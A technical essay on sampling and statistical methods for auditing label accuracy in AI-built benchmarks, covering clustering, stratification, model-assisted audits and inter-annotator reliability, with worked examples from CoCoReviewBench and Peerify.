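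The advantage shrinks or disappears in less clear cases. In IMDB, a set of labeled film reviews, 2.01% of the labels are wrong, a rate between the two limits. The sequential plan needed about 462 checks on average for this set, and the verdicts were inconclusive. With the looser limits of 2% and 5%, a single sample needed 305 checks, while an interval with a margin of 2 points needed only 260 if the builder had guessed the error rate correctly.

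Acceptance sampling needs fewer expert checks mainly because it only decides whether to accept a batch and doesn't estimate the batch's error rate. A batch that passes the 245-item plan might have 1% errors or 3%, since a batch with 3% errors passes about 70% of the time. Passing also doesn't establish how likely the batch is to be bad, because that depends on the pipeline that made it. If half of a pipeline's batches have 2% errors and half have 5%, about 9% of the accepted batches will have 5% errors. If nine in ten batches have 5% errors, that share rises to 48%, even though the plan and its consumer's risk are the same.

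## How should the sample be drawn when errors cluster or hard cases are rare?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent errors, but disputes over the same paper share a meta-review and authors, and often a reviewer. The pipeline may mislabel most of these disputes if the meta-review is vague, or label them all correctly if it addresses each objection. Because of this clustering, 400 disputes from 50 papers contain less information than 400 disputes from 400 papers.

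### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. If each cluster has m items, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the within-cluster correlation. It is 0 if two labels from the same paper are no more alike than labels from different papers, and 1 if all the labels in a paper are right or wrong together. Suppose two thirds of all labels are right and ρ is 0.5. If an annotator finds a correct label in a paper, the chance that the next one is also correct rises from 67% to 83%. If the first label is wrong, the chance falls to 33%.

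The formula comes from the variance of a sum of m labels, which has m terms for single labels and m(m − 1) terms for pairs. Each pair term is ρ times as large as a single-label term, so the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent labels.

The effective sample size is the number of checks divided by the design effect. It is how many independent checks would give the same precision. The table shows it for 50 papers with 8 disputes each, assuming 67% of the labels are right.

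| Within-paper correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 235 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 129 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 89 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50 | 13.0 |

Checking more disputes in the same papers hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even 80 disputes per paper would give an effective sample of only 99, because the effective sample can't exceed the number of papers divided by the correlation. Spreading the original 400 checks over 200 papers, with two disputes in each, would give an effective sample of 267 and a margin of 5.6 points. This could take more reading time, because an annotator may need to read a paper to judge even one dispute about it.

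A small correlation within clusters can make a confidence interval much wider if the clusters are large. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers notice when a figure contradicts the text of a paper. The study used 1,445 machine-written reviews of only 31 papers, and a pair of grading models accepted 47 reviews (3.3%) as having found the contradiction. The 95% interval, which allows for clustering by paper, runs from 1.6% to 5.2%, about twice as wide as it would be if the reviews were independent. This implies a design effect of nearly 4. With about 47 reviews per paper, a correlation of only about 0.06 is enough to produce that effect.

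The clustering is extreme in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. A model that answers one question about a rule correctly usually answers the others correctly too. The correlation is about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40 and the benchmark gives only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this widens the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 points to 7.5, which is too wide to separate three leading models that scored within a point of each other.

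Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found in simulations that formula-based intervals for clustered texts are accurate only if the analyst adjusts the degrees of freedom as well as the effective sample size. This means replacing the 1.96 in the formula with a larger number when there are few clusters, such as 2.01 for 50 papers or 2.26 for 10.

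Another option is the cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 50 papers from the 50 in the sample, allowing repeats, keeps all the labels from each, and recalculates the accuracy. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Anglin found that also redrawing the texts within each cluster is more accurate for moderately sized clusters but gives intervals that are too wide for very small ones.

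### What 50 papers can establish about CoCoReviewBench

In an appendix, Deng and colleagues report that per-paper accuracy on disputes averaged 66.67% across the audited papers. The annotators accepted every verdict in 48% of papers and none in 18%, and accuracy was between 40% and 60% in only 12%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the errors are concentrated in a subset of difficult papers.

The builders did not publish an interval, but these figures are enough to reconstruct a rough one. In a sample of 50, the percentages correspond to 24 papers that were entirely right, 9 that were entirely wrong and 17 in between. For the overall average to be 66.67%, those 17 must average about 55%. The spread is smallest if all 17 had exactly that accuracy, which gives a standard deviation between papers of about 0.375, a standard error of 0.375 / √50 = 0.053, and a 95% margin of 1.96 × 0.053, or 10.4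 points. The true margin is slightly larger, because the 17 papers did not all have the same accuracy, but it can't be much above 13 points. At its narrowest, the interval runs from about 56% to 77%.

This assumes the papers were a random draw, all 50 contained disputes, and the annotators were right. It also weights every paper equally, whereas the published figure of 66.83% for disputes with authors is weighted by words. The paper-level figures may also include disputes between reviewers.

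The margin doesn't depend on how many disputes each paper had, because the calculation treats each paper as one observation. But that number affects how strong the evidence of clustering is. If disputes were independent and each paper had 8, the pipeline would get all of them right in only about 4% of papers. With 2 per paper, it would get both right in 44% and both wrong in 11%, which is fairly close to the actual figures. Some clustering is likely, since disputes over the same paper have so much in common, but we can't tell how much without knowing the number of disputes in each paper.

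The 50% accuracy on rejected papers is even less certain, because it comes from only part of the sample. If area chairs had rejected 22 of the 50 papers, and accuracy varied as much among these as in the whole sample, the margin of error would be about 16 points.

### Sampling each group separately

A simple random sample leaves the number of items from any group, such as rejected papers, to chance. In a stratified sample, the builder divides the items into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Stratifying helps most when hard cases are rare.

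Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy items and 100 disputed ones. An expert checks 50 of each and finds that 48 of the easy labels (96%) and 30 of the disputed labels (60%) are correct. Overall, the expert has accepted 78 of 100 labels, but 78% is not a fair estimate for the benchmark, because disputed items make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the benchmark. Weighting each group by its real share gives

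0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.4%

A simple random sample of 100 would need no reweighting, but it would include only about 10 disputed items. If 6 of those were labeled correctly, the exact confidence interval for accuracy on disputed items would run from 26% to 88%. The builder would learn that the benchmark as a whole was fairly accurate, but would learn almost nothing about its hardest items.

A human audit can also be used to correct a pipeline's results. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes an automated search of 19,405 publications for predictive models that use legally regulated data. A human reviewer who couldn't see the AI's labels checked 1,000 publications, drawn to match the mix of sources in the full set and weighted to represent it. Based on the errors found, the study multiplies one of its main automated counts by 0.415, cutting it by more than half.

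### Dividing a fixed number of checks

The 50–50 split in the example is only one way to spend 100 checks. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the benchmark, here 90 easy items and 10 disputed ones. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall estimate. It makes the number of checks in each stratum proportional to

N_j × √(p_j(1 − p_j))

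where N_j is the number of items in the stratum and p_j is their accuracy. This comes to 900 × 0.196 = 176 for the easy items and 100 × 0.490 = 49 for the disputed ones, so about 78 of the 100 checks should go to easy items and 22 to disputed ones. Disputed items get more than their proportional share because their labels are harder to predict.

For any of these plans, the variance of the reweighted estimate is the sum over the strata of

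(N_j / N)² × (1 − n_j / N_j) × p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j

where N is the size of the benchmark and n_j is the number of checks in the stratum. The middle factor reduces the variance when the expert has checked a large part of a stratum. The next table gives the resulting margins of error, in percentage points.

| Plan | Easy items | Disputed items | Margin for whole benchmark | Margin for disputed items |
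|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 90 | about 10 | 4.9 | about 29 |
| Proportional | 90 | 10 | 4.5 | 29 |
| Neyman | 78 | 22 | 4.2 | 18 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 4.8 | 10 |

The choice of plan barely changes the overall margin of error but greatly changes the margin for disputed items. A builder who cares most about the disputed labels should probably split the checks equally and accept a slightly less precise overall figure.

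An equal split can do more harm when there are several strata and some are tiny. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) divided GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions into strata by the model's stated confidence. They already knew 80.54% of the answers were correct, so they could simulate audits and measure the error of each. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 points for an equal split, 2.46 for proportional allocation and 2.41 for Neyman allocation. The standard formula gives about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of 200. The equal split was therefore worse than not stratifying, because it put too many checks on confidence levels the model rarely reported.

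In the models Choi and colleagues tested, stated confidence was often far above accuracy. This overconfidence does not bias the estimate, because the auditor uses confidence only to sort the answers into strata, then measures each stratum's accuracy from a random sample.

Neyman allocation depends on accuracies the builder doesn't yet know, so Choi and colleagues first check 10 items from each stratum, then divide the remaining checks according to the results. They count the first 10 as known results and estimate the rest of the stratum from the second round alone. If they averaged both rounds instead, a lucky start would count for too much, because a stratum whose first 10 items all happen to be correct looks easy and gets few further checks.

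### Why suspicious items alone can't give an error rate

Many pipelines mark some labels as doubtful, and experts could check those first. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 1,220 records of developers' changes to skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for AI agents. The model also rated its confidence in each label. Two of the researchers checked 293 randomly drawn records and all 35 records with low-confidence labels. Ten records were in both groups, so the audit covered 318 records.

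Low confidence was a strong sign of a bad label. The researchers removed 31 of the 38 low-confidence labels (82%), but only about 4% of the model's labels in the random sample.

In the 25 extra low-confidence records, the researchers removed 25 labels and added 2. In the random sample, they removed 30 and added 136 that the model had missed. Anyone who checked only the low-confidence records would have concluded that the model assigned too many labels, when it mostly missed labels it should have assigned.

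Wu and colleagues therefore calculated their error rates from the random sample alone. In that sample, 95.9% of the model's labels were right, and the model found 83.9% of the labels it should have. Including the extra records without reweighting would have lowered the first figure to about 93%. They could have included them properly by treating the 35 doubtful records as a fully checked stratum, but this would have changed little, since the stratum is only 3% of the records. Their 95% interval for the first figure, 94.2% to 97.1%, is probably a little too narrow, because it treats labels from the same record as independent.

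Checking the doubtful records was still worthwhile because the researchers could correct them, but it didn't show how many errors were left in the other records.

The same problem arises when a pipeline flags items and experts check only those. They can count the false alarms but not the misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with AI-labeled data in statistical studies, recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items and focusing the unflagged checks where misses are most likely. For a benchmark built from peer reviews, experts would also check opinions in which the pipeline found no dispute, perhaps starting with those that received a long reply from the authors.

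Zhang and colleagues included both flagged and unflagged items when they audited their two grading models. A random sample of 100 reviews would have contained only about 3 of the 47 that the graders had accepted. They instead fixed five strata in advance:

- 20 reviews that the graders had accepted
- 30 near-misses that seemed to criticize the wrong part of the paper
- 20 near-misses based on a wrong premise
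- 15 reviews on which the graders had reached no verdict
- 15 reviews that mentioned the figure without criticism or left it out

Two of the researchers each received the reviews in a different shuffled order, without the name of the model that wrote them or the graders' verdicts. A hidden key recorded the full size of the group each item was drawn from, so that reweighting could correct for the oversampling. The plan was to calculate confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole papers. The scoring program produced no results until both researchers had finished.

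The two researchers agreed closely on whether a review had found the contradiction, with a kappa of 0.898. Of the 19 reviews that the graders had accepted and the researchers could decide on, both researchers confirmed only 10. They did not jointly confirm any review that the graders had rejected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the graders were lenient, but warn that the sample is too small and selective to show how often the graders are right across all the reviews.

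If 10 out of 19 is also the share of genuine finds among all 47 accepted reviews, AI reviewers found the contradiction about 25 times, in 1.7% of reviews instead of 3.3%. But the exact interval for that share is 29% to 76%, so the number of genuine finds could be from 14 to 36. The researchers also checked only about 65 of the roughly 1,220 rejected reviews. Even if those 65 had been a random sample, finding no misses among them would be compatible with about 55 misses among all the rejected reviews, which is more than the 47 accepted reviews.

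### Letting predictions guide the checks

In a model-assisted audit, a model predicts which labels are wrong, experts check more of the doubtful ones, and a correction removes the resulting bias. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, choose a stratum with a known probability, then check a random item from it. For the error rate, each check gives the estimate

predicted error rate + (stratum's share of items / probability of choosing it) × (result − prediction for that stratum)

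where the result is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

Suppose the true error rate is 4% among the 900 easy labels and 40% among the 100 disputed ones, or 7.6% overall. The model predicts 5% and 30%, or 7.5% overall. The auditor tosses a coin to choose which group to sample from, so the first check has four possible outcomes.

| Item | Label | Probability | Estimate of overall error rate |
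|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | wrong | 20% | 7.5% + 0.2 × 70% = 21.5% |
| Disputed | right | 30% | 7.5% − 0.2 × 30% = 1.5% |
| Easy | wrong | 2% | 7.5% + 1.8 × 95% = 178.5% |
| Easy | right | 48% | 7.5% − 1.8 × 5% = −1.5% |

Some of these estimates are absurd, but their probability-weighted average is exactly 7.6%. This works for any predictions, as long as the auditor sets them before the check and every stratum with unchecked items has some chance of selection. Better predictions make the estimates less scattered, so the audit needs fewer checks. Neglecting a large group is risky because one unexpected error there can greatly distort the estimate, as in the 178.5% case.

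Lin and colleagues tested their method on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya. It typically needed 603 checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, with an interval that stays valid whenever the auditor decides to stop. An older method with the same guarantee needed 4,021 checks, and a textbook interval without it needed 1,481. Clustered errors make a simple random sample of whole clusters less informative, but here they helped the researchers find errors, because they clustered strongly by camera station. The researchers could use the stations to define strata and concentrate on those where the labels were most uncertain.

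Savings of this size aren't typical. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a similar method that needed about 870 human labels on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. The approach is most useful when errors are rare and a model can predict where they are. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to posts that break a platform's rules. It uses a model to sample likely violations more often, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

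A builder can also have a model judge every item and use human checks only to measure the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts a share q of all labels, a share s of the correct ones and a share α of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is

(q − α) / (s − α)

For example, if a judge accepts 90% of all labels, 95% of correct labels (s) and 40% of wrong labels (α), the true accuracy is (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or about 91%. The builder needs human checks to estimate s and α, and dividing by s − α magnifies any error in those estimates. Wrong labels are also rare in a good benchmark, so experts may have to check many items to find enough of them to estimate α.

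Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a judge with a model whose answers it checked. On text questions, only 6 pairings needed fewer human labels than a simple random audit, even under favorable assumptions, and on questions with images none did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. *SALUS* (2026) also found a small gain when it combined an automatic error detector with 200 hand-checked items per benchmark. On one benchmark of database questions, the margin of error was 6 points, compared with about 7 using the hand-checked items alone.

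## How is accuracy calculated for each step, and what does weighting by length do?

The calculations so far have mostly counted every checked label once. Deng and colleagues instead weighted their accuracy figures by length. The formula is

word-weighted accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of words in item i, and cᵢ is 1 if the annotators accept its label and 0 if they reject it.

Suppose an annotator checks the labels on three reviews of 600, 200 and 200 words, and rejects only the label on the longest. Two of the three labels are correct, so unweighted accuracy is 67%. But the correct labels cover only 400 of the 1,000 words, so word-weighted accuracy is 40%.

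Length-weighted accuracy minus unweighted accuracy equals the covariance of length and correctness divided by the average length. In the example, this is −88.9 / 333.3, or −27 points. If long items are as likely to be right as short ones, the covariance is about zero and the two figures are nearly equal.

Even then, weighting has a cost, because a few long items can dominate the result. The effective sample size is

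(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which is 1,000² / 440,000, or about 2.3 reviews instead of 3. In a large audit where the standard deviation of the lengths equals their average, weighting cuts the effective sample in half. Clustering within papers reduces it further.

### Words, disputes, reviews or papers

Accuracy can be calculated in other ways. An audit might cover ten disputes from two papers. In paper A, one reviewer has six disputes, and the pipeline decides two of them correctly. A second reviewer has two, and the pipeline decides both correctly. Paper B has one reviewer with two disputes, and the pipeline decides both of those correctly too. The four wrong verdicts concern opinions of 100 words each, and the six correct ones concern opinions of 50 words each.

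| Unit that counts equally | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 300 / 700 | 43% |
| Dispute | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Paper | (50% + 100%) / 2 | 75% |
| Review | (33% + 100% + 100%) / 3 | 78% |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Medical statisticians have the same problem in trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as hospitals or villages, to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* distinguishes the average effect across participants from the average effect across clusters. The two can differ when results depend on cluster size, for example because small and large hospitals are staffed differently. The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for such trials, treats the weighting as part of the definition of the effect.

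Weighting by length makes sense when the builder wants to know how much of the text is right. It suits segmentation, where a mistake puts a stretch of text in the wrong place. There is also some reason to use it for CoCoReviewBench, whose pipeline keeps the longest acceptable opinion in each group, so long opinions are more likely to become references.

But length is a poor measure of how much an error affects the benchmark's scores. The scoring model gives an AI reviewer a mark from 1 to 5 in each subcategory, and the builders average the marks. A 30-word opinion about notation can matter as much as a 300-word opinion about experiments if each is the only reference in its subcategory. Counting each combination of paper and subcategory once would be closer to how the benchmark calculates scores.

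It is also unclear whether the builders counted the words in the opinion being checked or in the whole review it came from. They say they weighted by the number of words in the "corresponding review", which could mean either. If they used the whole review, a 20-word remark in a 1,000-word review counts five times as much as the same remark in a 200-word review, and it's hard to see why it should.

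The choice of weighting may not matter much for the disputes with authors, since the word-weighted accuracy and the average across papers are almost equal. The builders don't report an accuracy that counts each dispute once.

### Three accuracies for the same step

A pipeline step can produce a wrong result because it did its own job badly or because an earlier step gave it bad input. This leads to three different measures:

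- accuracy on correct input, which covers only the items that all earlier steps got right
- accuracy on real input, which covers everything the step receives, including earlier mistakes
- end-to-end accuracy, the share of items that are right at every step

Let u be the share of items with correct input, a the step's accuracy on those items, and b its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on real input is then ua + (1 − u)b, and end-to-end accuracy is ua. The difference, (1 − u)b, is the share of items for which the step gave the right answer despite an earlier mistake.

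The cleanest way to compare a step's accuracy on correct and real input is to run it twice on the same items. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Peerify* for a system that checks whether a paper supports what reviewers say about it. They took 500 claims directly from papers, so the right answer was always "supported". The model o4-mini gave that answer for 98.8% of the claims when it received the paragraph each claim came from, and for 90.4% when it received ten passages chosen by a search program. The search step therefore lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

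A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, did better with the search results (86.0%) than with the exact paragraph (81.6%), probably because the surrounding text helped. So the input a builder considers correct isn't always the most useful.

Human audits rarely include such an experiment. Annotators instead sort the finished items by whether the earlier steps were right, then compare the later step's accuracy in the two groups. This comparison is weaker because an ambiguous opinion may be hard for every step, so the later step might have failed on it even with correct input.

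### Why the accuracies can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the accuracies of the steps gives the end-to-end accuracy if each figure after the first is the accuracy on correct input. If the figures are accuracies on real input, multiplying them works only when errors at different steps are independent.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives an example with ten elements that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten are right 35% of the time. The paper notes that language models' errors aren't independent, and that the true share can be lower when one mistake causes others. But if each element's overall accuracy stays at 90%, fully correct outputs become more common when errors occur together. In the extreme case, all ten elements are always right or wrong together, and 90% of outputs are fully correct.

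If two steps are correct on shares p and q of the same items, the share of items where both are correct is at least p + q − 1 and at most the smaller of p and q, however the errors in the two steps are related. For example, if each step is 90% accurate, both are correct on between 80% and 90% of items.

The effect of early mistakes varies a lot. In the systems that *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) examined, most failures that later steps couldn't repair began with a bad plan in the first step.

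Early mistakes can also become harder to spot. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of models in which the first misstates a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. A later model bases an analysis on that number, and the last model, without access to the source documents, approves it as well reasoned. In the study's tests, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of false statements after the first stage but only 50.9% after the fourth. A check at the end of the chain only reduced the share of surviving errors from 60.7% to 58.4%. Human annotators who see a finished label without its source are in much the same position as the last model.

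Steps can also lose information without making an obvious mistake. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that splitting a problem into stages lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 points, because later stages no longer had the original problem. The remedy was to show the problem again to the stage after the loss. An annotator who judges a step only by the input it received will mistake this kind of failure for a correct answer. CoCoReviewBench runs this risk because its last call decides technical disputes without the paper.

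### Disputes with authors in CoCoReviewBench

Deng and colleagues published enough detail to separate the three accuracies. For disputes between reviewers and authors, they define input as clean if the pipeline classified the opinion correctly. Annotators found an error rate of 31.41% on clean input, which covers 89.01% of the words, and 47.45% on the other 10.99%. Multiplying these figures gives the following breakdown of all the words.

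| Classification | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.05% | 27.96% | 89.01% |
| Wrong | 5.78% | 5.21% | 10.99% |
| Total | 66.83% | 33.17% | 100% |

The total in the first column matches the published 66.83%, so the published figure is accuracy on real input. Accuracy on clean input is slightly higher, at 68.59%. End-to-end accuracy is lower, at about 61%, because a verdict can be right even when the opinion is in the wrong category.

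The builders conclude that earlier errors carry forward but aren't the main problem, and the table supports this. Only about 16% of the text with wrong verdicts had a wrong category. If the pipeline classified every opinion correctly, and verdicts on the opinions it had misclassified became as accurate as the others, overall accuracy would rise by less than 2 points.

The 16-point difference between the two error rates may have little to do with carried-over errors. The model that decides these disputes doesn't receive the category, although a wrong category can affect the verdict indirectly by changing how the pipeline splits an opinion that seems to cover several subjects. A simpler explanation is that vague opinions are hard both to classify and to judge. Deng and colleagues likewise attribute part of the remaining error to the difficulty of the disputes.

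The label "clean" also doesn't account for errors in the first segmentation. If the segmentation call attached the wrong reply to an opinion but the category was right, the table would still count the input as clean.

### One long item in the disputes between reviewers

For disputes between reviewers, the input is clean if both the category and the grouping were right. This was true of 73.15% of the words, and the error rate on those words was 24.63%. End-to-end accuracy is therefore 0.7315 × 0.7537, or 55.1%.

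The other 26.85% of the words belong to only two items, and the builders sensibly don't report an error rate for them. Overall accuracy was 81.40%, and clean items contributed 55.1 points of it, so the other 26.3 points must come from these two items. If the annotators accepted or rejected each item as a whole, they accepted one that held about 26% of all the words and rejected one that held less than 1%.

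Had the annotators rejected both items, accuracy would have fallen from 81.40% to 55.1%. One judgment about one long item is worth 26 points.

This also limits the effective sample size. When one item has 26.3% of the weight, the effective sample can't exceed 1 / 0.263², or about 14, however many other items there are. With 14 independent items, the textbook margin of error would be about 20 points. The audit also may not have contained many disputes of this kind. At the benchmark's average rate, only about 11 of the 50 papers would have had one in which the pipeline found a reviewer wrong.

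Accuracy on clean input is 75.4%, below the overall figure. It is very unlikely that the pipeline really does better when its earlier steps fail, and the gap disappears if we leave out the one long item.

Multiplying the published accuracies gives the wrong result for both kinds of dispute. For disputes with authors, 85.45% × 66.83% is 57%, below the actual 61%. For disputes between reviewers, 85.45% × 93.41% × 81.40% is 65%, above the actual 55%. The published figures for classification and grouping aren't limited to opinions in dispute, and the accuracies for the disputes already include items with faulty input.

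Scoring an AI reviewer adds another step, in which a small model sorts the reviewer's comments into the same 23 subcategories. Human annotators put the model's accuracy at 87.09%. If its mistakes were independent of the pipeline's, a comment and its matching reference would both be in the right subcategory about 74% of the time. But the builders trained the small model on the pipeline's labels, so it probably repeats some of the pipeline's mistakes. Shared mistakes can help scoring, because if both put complaints about missing baselines in the same wrong subcategory, the scoring model can still compare them.

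### When models check one another

In their other check, the builders used 180 more papers and compared six models with one another instead of with people. They call this a leave-one-out test, in which the other five models supply the answer for the sixth.

For the four calls that find and decide disputes, however, each model's own vote counted toward the answer key, with half credit for a tie. Suppose six models answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. Each would agree with the majority of the other five half the time. Measured against a majority that includes its own vote, each would score 66%. (The builders used F1, a score that combines false alarms and misses, so the inflation in their figures will differ.)

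All six models also received the same input, which came from the best model at the previous step. If that model had split an opinion badly, all six would have worked from the bad split and might well have agreed with one another.

When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their rate of disagreement. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because both models can give the same wrong answer.

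The best argument for consensus is that a question can have many wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that consensus works well when models' errors are largely unrelated, because the models that are right agree and the rest tend to give different answers. But a dispute has only two possible verdicts, so all the models that get it wrong give the same answer. The paper also calculates a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model agrees on one wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect.

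They aren't rare. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The design-effect formula for clustered labels then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

so the nine models were worth about two independent votes. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those, about one in eleven, they disagreed with the human majority. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these answers may be reasonable minority readings. With the same correlation, six models would be worth 2.0 votes.

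Deng and colleagues used two models each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are more likely to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Using models from different companies helps, but probably not enough. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), an OpenAI model and three Anthropic models all got the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions wrong.

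A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

In CoCoReviewBench, agreement between models poorly predicted what the PhD students would accept. Grouping had the lowest agreement score but the highest human accuracy, while the two calls for disputes with authors had much higher agreement scores and the lowest human accuracy. However, the agreement scores aren't strictly comparable across calls, and the students may have been wrong about some disputes.

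### The two audits of Peerify

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues also combined models with human checks. Their benchmark has 800 claims from reviews of 84 conference papers. Each claim has a label for how well the paper supports it: supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. They published audits of two parts of their work.

The first audit covered a model that decided whether two claims meant the same thing. The researchers used this model to compare programs that extract claims from reviews. An annotator who hadn't worked on the pipeline judged 150 pairs without seeing the model's answers. The annotator's judgments matched the model's on 134 pairs (89.3%, 95% Wilson interval 83% to 93%).

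The blind design is good, but much of the agreement could be due to chance. The model matched about 88% of the extracted claims to a reference claim. If that rate also holds for the sampled pairs, and the annotator said "same" equally often, the two would agree on about 79% of pairs by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.5.

The second audit checked the labels. Two annotators trained in computer science labeled 300 of the claims and settled their differences by discussion. The benchmark's labels matched theirs on 271 claims, or 90.3%, with a kappa of 0.87. Only 3 of the 29 mismatches were between "supported" and "not supported".

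However, the benchmark has two sets of labels for the same 800 claims. One is based on the authors' replies to the reviews and the other on the text of the paper. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues say that the human labels support using both sets, but they can't both have matched people on 271 of the same 300 claims. Each set would then differ from the human labels on 29 claims, so the two sets would have to match each other on at least

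271 + 271 − 300 = 242

claims. The paper reports that they match on only 175 of all 800.

So the audit can support at most one set at this level. Even if all 175 matches were among the 300 audited claims, the other set could agree with people on at most 175 + 29 = 204 claims, or 68%. If the audited claims had the same match rate as the whole benchmark, about 66 of them would be matches, and the limit would fall to 95 claims, or 32%.

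The annotators probably checked the labels based on authors' replies, although the caption of the detailed comparison names the set based on the paper's text. The comparison includes 117 "partially supported" labels, but the set based on the paper's text has only 93 in all 800 claims. The proportions also fit the set based on authors' replies much better. If so, the paper reports no human accuracy figure for the labels based on the paper's text.

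The two sets match on 175 claims, barely more than the 163 or so expected by chance given how often each uses the four labels (a kappa of about 0.02). Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the 175 as a high-confidence subset because they take agreement between different kinds of evidence to show that a claim is clear, but most of these matches could be coincidences.

The 90.3% also reflects human work done before the audit. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first labeled each claim separately, based on the authors' replies. They disagreed on 320 of the 800 claims, and a person settled each disagreement. The final label matched GPT-5-mini's on 638 claims (80%) and Claude's on 616 (77%), so a builder who used either model alone shouldn't expect 90% accuracy.

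The second audit also took the wording of the claims as given. When the researchers compared extraction programs, o4-mini rated only 45.1% of the chosen program's claims as making exactly one checkable assertion. The researchers filtered the claims afterwards, and o4-mini may have been too strict. But if a claim combines two assertions and the paper supports only one, "partially supported" can be the correct label for a badly extracted claim. The 90.3% is therefore the accuracy of the labels on the claims as extracted, and the share of claims that are both extracted and labeled correctly could be much lower.

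## How reliable are the experts who do the checking?

All of these accuracies are calculated as if the annotators' verdicts were correct. The simplest way to test that is to have two experts judge the same item separately. If they disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 review comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers wrote some of the comments, and three AI reviewers wrote the rest. Each scientist judged comments on papers from their own subfield. They first decided whether a comment's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale. If they rated it at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough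 evidence for it.

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same comments. The table shows how often the two agreed. Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates.

| Question | Comments | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
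| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Significance has the lowest percentage agreement but the highest kappa. The study's authors prefer AC1, and conclude that agreement on correctness is almost perfect.

The counts behind the first row suggest otherwise. The scientists rated significance only for comments they had called correct, so the 743 comments in the second row should be the ones that both called correct. They agreed on 779 of 908 comments (85.8%), so both called 36 comments incorrect, and they disagreed on the other 129. These counts reproduce the published kappa of 0.28. The same calculation also works separately for comments by human reviewers and by AI reviewers.

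| Written by | Both say correct | Split | Both say incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 470 | 87 | 11 |
| AI reviewers | 273 | 42 | 25 |

When one scientist called a human reviewer's comment incorrect, the other agreed only 20% of the time. Rejecting comments at random, at the same rates, would have produced about 10% agreement. For AI reviewers' comments, agreement was 54%, perhaps because the AI reviewers had to quote the passages they criticized, which makes a mistake easier to spot.

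The scientists agreed on most of the good comments, but hardly at all on which ones were bad. This is discouraging for a benchmark like CoCoReviewBench, which is supposed to remove human reviewers' mistaken comments.

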